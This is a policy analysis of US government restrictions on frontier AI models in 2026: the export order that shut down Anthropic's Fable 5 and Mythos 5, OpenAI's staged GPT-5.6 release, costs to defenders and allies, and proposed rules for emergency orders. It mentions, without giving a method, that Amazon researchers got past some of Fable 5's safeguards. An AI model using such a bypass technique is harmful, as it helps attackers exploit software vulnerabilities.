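Digital signatures, which computers use to check that an update comes from its maker, need a different calculation. An attacker gains nothing by recording them, but anyone who can break the method can forge new ones, so organisations have to finish replacing the method before the attack exists. After December 2026, planners can't be sure that *z* is above zero for every method now in use. An organisation that can't replace an old system soon can send the system's traffic through a connection protected by the new methods, and accept software updates for it only after someone has checked them in another way.

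## Restricting who may use a model

Most organisations need weeks to repair a known flaw and will need years to replace their cryptography. A government can try to give them some of that time by keeping a strong model away from attackers. The US government tried this twice in June 2026. It ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two models, after which nobody could use them. It also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of another model to about 20 approved customers.

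### Five tools

| Tool | Legal basis in the US | How fast it works | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a delay | None needed, since the developer can refuse | Hours, if the developer agrees | Officials drop the request, or the developer launches anyway |
| Staged release to chosen users | Voluntary; Executive Order 14409 lets officials and developers choose trusted partners together | Days, to agree a list | Add customers until everyone has access |
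| Identity checks | Usually the developer's own terms; an export order can make them necessary | Weeks or months to build | Stop checking, though some customers will have left |
| Export control | The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations | Hours | The Commerce Department withdraws the order or exempts named users; a court can also strike it down |
| Conditions on government purchases | Procurement law and the contracts themselves | At once for new contracts, months for existing ones | Change the contract or lift the ban; the supplier can sue |

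The speeds for identity checks and purchases are estimates.

A developer may comply with a request out of goodwill or because it fears harsher measures. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that companies now know there are "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary process.

Identity checks are difficult because a developer that has a customer's name and card number still doesn't know their nationality. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide to the June order by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, told companies to consider whether they need controls to check nationality, though someone using a stolen account would pass most of them.

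Purchasing rules do not stop criminals from using a model. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, the US administration told all federal agencies to stop using the models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that a "supply chain risk" label also barred defence contractors from using them on Pentagon work. These restrictions kept the models from some of the government's own defenders. Purchasing power is more useful when governments make contracts conditional on terms such as prompt reporting of misuse.

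Export control was the only compulsory tool the government used in June to limit the public's access, and its legal basis was doubtful. The Commerce Department sent an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology and on a rule against exports for foreign military intelligence. But the rule concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, and the letter covered foreigners from every country. The department had also said in three published opinions that using software remotely isn't an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests it didn't already have that power.

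The department's best answer may be that giving someone access to a model is like handing over the technology if they can train a rival model on enough of its outputs. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes this argument but says it would probably fail, because the rules don't treat a similar case as an export. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet showing that version to a foreigner in the US doesn't count as an export.

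### Nineteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5 to a small number of partners for defensive work. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards.

Officials were already uneasy about who had access to Anthropic's models. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the company had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 Mythos partners the administration had approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

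Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials about it on Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies also called the administration that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, but The Decoder reports that the 90 minutes began with the formal letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. By either account, the models were still running when the deadline passed. They were offline by about 10 p.m.

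The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use the models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, although the letter had not ordered a complete shutdown.

Talks the following week failed to end the controls. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. On 26 June, the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

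Published counts of how long the restrictions lasted differ because they end on different days. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) counts 18 days to the end of the legal controls, and De Mooy counts 19, which matches the return of public access. Some American users were cleared to use Mythos 5 again after 14 days. Some foreign partners waited more than 19 days, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore their access.

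### Why the government acted

The official reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The letter gave no specific evidence. Kessler later told Congress that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that this work belonged to CAISI.

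Most reports gave the jailbreak as the trigger. Officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude, and in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) they said it had failed to "honor" the executive order of 2 June. It is unclear what honouring the order would have involved, since the framework for sharing models didn't exist until August. People close to Anthropic said the government had known about the release and hadn't objected, or had even approved it.

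All of these reasons may have played a part, but each would justify a different response. If officials were worried about the jailbreak, Anthropic could repair the safeguards. If they distrusted the partner list, they could remove names from it. If they feared a foreign intelligence service, they needed to know what it could do with these models that it couldn't already do.

### What defenders lost

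Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier in June. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026) that many of them were using it to find vulnerabilities and test new ways of working. She warned that the nationality rule could also split security teams, which often include foreign engineers. By 16 June nearly 150 security leaders had signed a letter asking the administration to reverse the order, according to Axios (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

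Nobody seems to have published a count of the flaws that went undiscovered or unfixed during the shutdown. The complaints are believable, but some of the people making them also wanted their tools back for commercial reasons.

Some of the disruption lasted after the models returned. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. A programmer trying to fix a flaw may therefore get less help from Fable 5 than before the order.

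### Prudent or arbitrary?

The officials had some good reasons to act. Anthropic itself had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release without strong safeguards, even though billions of dollars were invested in the company's success. If the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared, criminals could have used it within hours, whereas the government could reverse a mistaken shutdown. Officials also tried persuasion first, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that they would not have acted if Anthropic had taken the problem seriously and moved to fix it.

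The evidence published since then makes the jailbreak look much less serious. Anthropic reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an exploit, and all eight other models the company tested could do the same. One of them was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer, so a Chinese intelligence service wouldn't have needed an American licence or a jailbreak to get that result.

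Anthropic had an obvious stake in this finding. But it showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, and she also thought the response was far out of proportion. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong, although the public learned of that judgement, too, from Anthropic.

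The jailbreak does not explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. The Amazon report concerned Fable 5's safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to begin with, so Anthropic gave it only to partners it had chosen. When the government relaxed the order, it restored access for some of those partners first. This makes sense if officials were worried about unknown members of the public, but then they could have exempted the partners on 12 June.

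A pause of two or three days seems defensible given what officials knew that Friday. In that time, CAISI could probably have run the Amazon prompts on other public models. Eighteen days of worldwide controls, with no published evidence and no exemptions in the first two weeks, are much harder to justify. Classified evidence about who was trying to obtain the models could change this judgement.

The order produced some concessions. Anthropic promised to expand the government's early access to its strongest models and their safeguards, to provide staff and computing power for joint research, and to warn the government quickly about serious jailbreaks. But it had already been working with government testers for nearly two years, so some of this might have happened anyway.

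### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day the government eased the controls on Mythos 5. Two White House offices had asked the company to start by giving access to a small group of approved customers. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch.

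According to Quartz (2026), 20 partners were to get access, and OpenAI's chief executive told staff that the government was approving customers one at a time. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI said it supplied names and the government gave feedback. CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The model launched publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview.

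Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given a "green light" for OpenAI's launch. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". OpenAI could legally have launched at any time, but it had good reason to wait because two weeks earlier the government had used export controls against a competitor that declined to withdraw a model.

This approach did far less damage than the order against Anthropic because it didn't take away a model customers already had, and the launch came within the "coming weeks" OpenAI had promised. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI still objected that the process kept the best tools from defenders and from partners abroad.

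The government hasn't published its criteria for choosing trusted partners. The public knows only that the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were American and operated or defended critical infrastructure. De Mooy calls the approach industrial policy without accountability because smaller companies, researchers and charities have no standing to negotiate access. A water company with 40 employees could be as worth protecting as a bank but have no one in Washington to request access on its behalf.

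Adding partners also adds risk. If each partner has a 1% chance of losing control of an account during the preview, the chance that at least one of 20 partners does is 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). With 100 partners it is 63%, and with the roughly 160 on Anthropic's expanded list it is 80%. A stolen account is less serious than a stolen model, because the developer can cut off the account once it notices, but the risk is still a good reason to choose partners carefully.

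Three published tests would cover most of what matters when deciding on an applicant: how many other organisations depend on its software or services, whether it can fix the vulnerabilities it finds, and whether it can protect its accounts. A maintainer of widely used open-source code might do well on the first two and need help with the third. Officials could publish these tests while keeping the partners' names secret.

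### The allies' problem

Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without warning. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a draft that has not been peer reviewed, notes that they also had no contractual remedy. A better contract with Anthropic would have made little difference, because the company was willing to supply the models but US law prevented it. A guarantee of access would therefore have to bind the US government.

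The European Union began pushing for guaranteed access within days of the shutdown, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. Its legal powers are of little help in getting that access, because they can't force the US government to allow a useful model into Europe. Riegler and colleagues note that the European Commission can restrict a model's availability if necessary, which can help keep a dangerous model out.

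Few allies could build a replacement for a model they were barred from using. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that two countries control about 90% of the computing power for frontier models, and that the cost of keeping up with the leaders multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. After three years, a country that matched today's leaders and kept its budget fixed would have between 1/8 and 1/43 of the money it needed (2³ = 8 and 3.5³ ≈ 43).

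The paper therefore recommends several partial measures: negotiated guarantees, running models on computers inside the country, open-weight models as a reserve, shared regional projects and better basic security. The open-weight reserve is the quickest to arrange, and nobody can withdraw a model that a government has downloaded. But it would be weaker, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. A British hospital could use one on its source code without the developer seeing the code by running the model on its own isolated machines, though somebody would still have to check the model's advice.

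The paper also accepts that this danger is mostly in the future, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings. For now, unpatched servers would harm an ally more than three weeks without Mythos. That could change if the ally's software makers come to rely on such a model to find flaws before attackers do.

### How much time a restriction buys

A restriction delays attackers only until it ends or they can get a similar model elsewhere. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, an alternative to Anthropic's models, went on general sale 27 days after the June order. OpenAI rated it competitive with Mythos Preview, the April model, on one exploit-writing benchmark. Mythos 5 was slightly stronger, so GPT-5.6, which had its own safeguards, would not have given attackers everything they had been denied. Even so, a six-month ban on Anthropic alone would have delayed attackers by less than a month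 if they could get past OpenAI's safeguards. The request to stage GPT-5.6's release at least dealt with both companies at once.

Open-weight models trail the leading models by about four to seven months, which limits how long restrictions can keep a capability from attackers, and no American order can extend that time by much. Kimi K3, for example, was already due to be available for download by 27 July. Attackers can also get more from a weaker model by using a better scaffold, which is one reason Riegler and colleagues consider restrictions on models necessary but not sufficient.

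Restricting access might also slow the open-weight developers, if they train on American models' answers. In September 2026 the NSA, FBI and CISA issued an advisory on this practice, called distillation. It isn't clear how much of the Chinese developers' progress depends on distillation. Suppose a developer needs ten million answers and can collect half a million a day without getting caught, which would take 20 days. If the model becomes unavailable after three days, the developer keeps the 1.5 million answers it has collected and can resume when the model returns. The restriction delays the developer for no longer than the restriction lasts. A staged release works better against distillation because it prevents most of the copying from the first day, provided that partners' accounts are secure.

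Defenders' repair times show what these delays are worth. With a median of 43 days for flaws already under attack, and the same chance of repair every day, the share repaired after *t* days is

1 − 2^(−*t*/43).

| Time gained | Days | Share of repairs finished |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6's staged release | 13 | 19% |
| Shutdown of Fable 5 | 19 | 26% |
| June order to GPT-5.6's public launch | 27 | 35% |
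| Open-weight lag, shorter estimate | About 122 | 86% |
| Open-weight lag, longer estimate | About 213 | 97% |

These shares are too high, because the median probably leaves out unfinished repairs. It also counts time only from when a patch exists. Nineteen days would be enough for a browser maker with its own engineers to fix a flaw it already knew about, but would make little difference to a town council.

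During the shutdown, defenders also lost access to Mythos 5. They could still repair flaws they knew about, but they couldn't use the model to find more. For flaws that only a model this strong can find, a restriction that stops both attackers and defenders from using it mostly delays the race between them.

### When a restriction is worth its cost

A restriction pays for itself if

*q* × *s* × *H* > *C*.

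Here *q* is the chance that, without the restriction, attackers would use the model for a serious attack in that period, *s* is the share of this risk that the restriction removes, *H* is the harm from such an attack, and *C* is the cost of the restriction.

Suppose a serious attack would cost $500 million, and the restriction would prevent only half of such attacks because the other attackers would find another model. If 150 organisations each lose $10,000 of defensive work a day for 19 days, the restriction costs $28.5 million. It is then worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is above about 11%. If officials exempt nine in ten of those organisations, that threshold falls to about 1%.

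These figures are invented, apart from the 150 organisations and the 19 days. They also leave out ordinary customers, although Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Including their losses would strengthen the case for restricting a model before its launch, when nobody depends on it.

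Restrictions are most likely to be worthwhile when the model gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere, defenders keep their access, and there is a specific repair to finish. If a model can easily find a flaw in hospital software and the software's maker needs ten days to ship a patch, a two-week delay gives the maker time to do so. A delay "until we understand the risk" has no set end and may continue after it stops being useful.

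### Conditions for acting fast

Governments will sometimes have to act before they have good evidence. They can still decide the rules for a fast restriction in advance.

The order should state what triggers it. For a jailbreak, that could be a government tester confirming that it lets users do something harmful that no public model will do. Anthropic's draft severity scale would help, since it considers how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do and how easily others could find the technique. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score close to zero for what it adds to existing tools. A government tester should do the scoring, because a developer will be tempted to understate the severity of a jailbreak of its own model.

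A restriction should also have an end date. The June letter applied "until further notice", according to News Times (2026). De Mooy proposes a maximum review period, after which the model may be released unless officials invoke a defined legal power and explain why. An emergency order could last 72 hours, long enough for a side-by-side test, with one extension to 14 days if the test confirms the danger. A longer order should require approval from a more senior official and a published reason.

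Governments need to set exemptions for defenders before an emergency, because they cannot vet a hundred organisations in an afternoon. In June, officials already had a list of 111 approved Mythos partners. They could have attached it to the letter, leaving out any they had come to distrust. The exemption should cover those organisations' foreign staff, as the 26 June letter eventually did, and also defenders in allied countries.

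Finally, someone other than the official who signed the order should review it. Kessler said that the June letter had needed no formal sign-off from other departments. Four members of Congress from both parties later had to ask the Commerce Secretary who could restore access and on what criteria, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The company should receive the evidence in writing, except anything that must stay classified, and should be able to appeal to another authority. Within a month of the order ending, the reviewer should report whether attackers had found a substitute and which repairs defenders had finished in the meantime.
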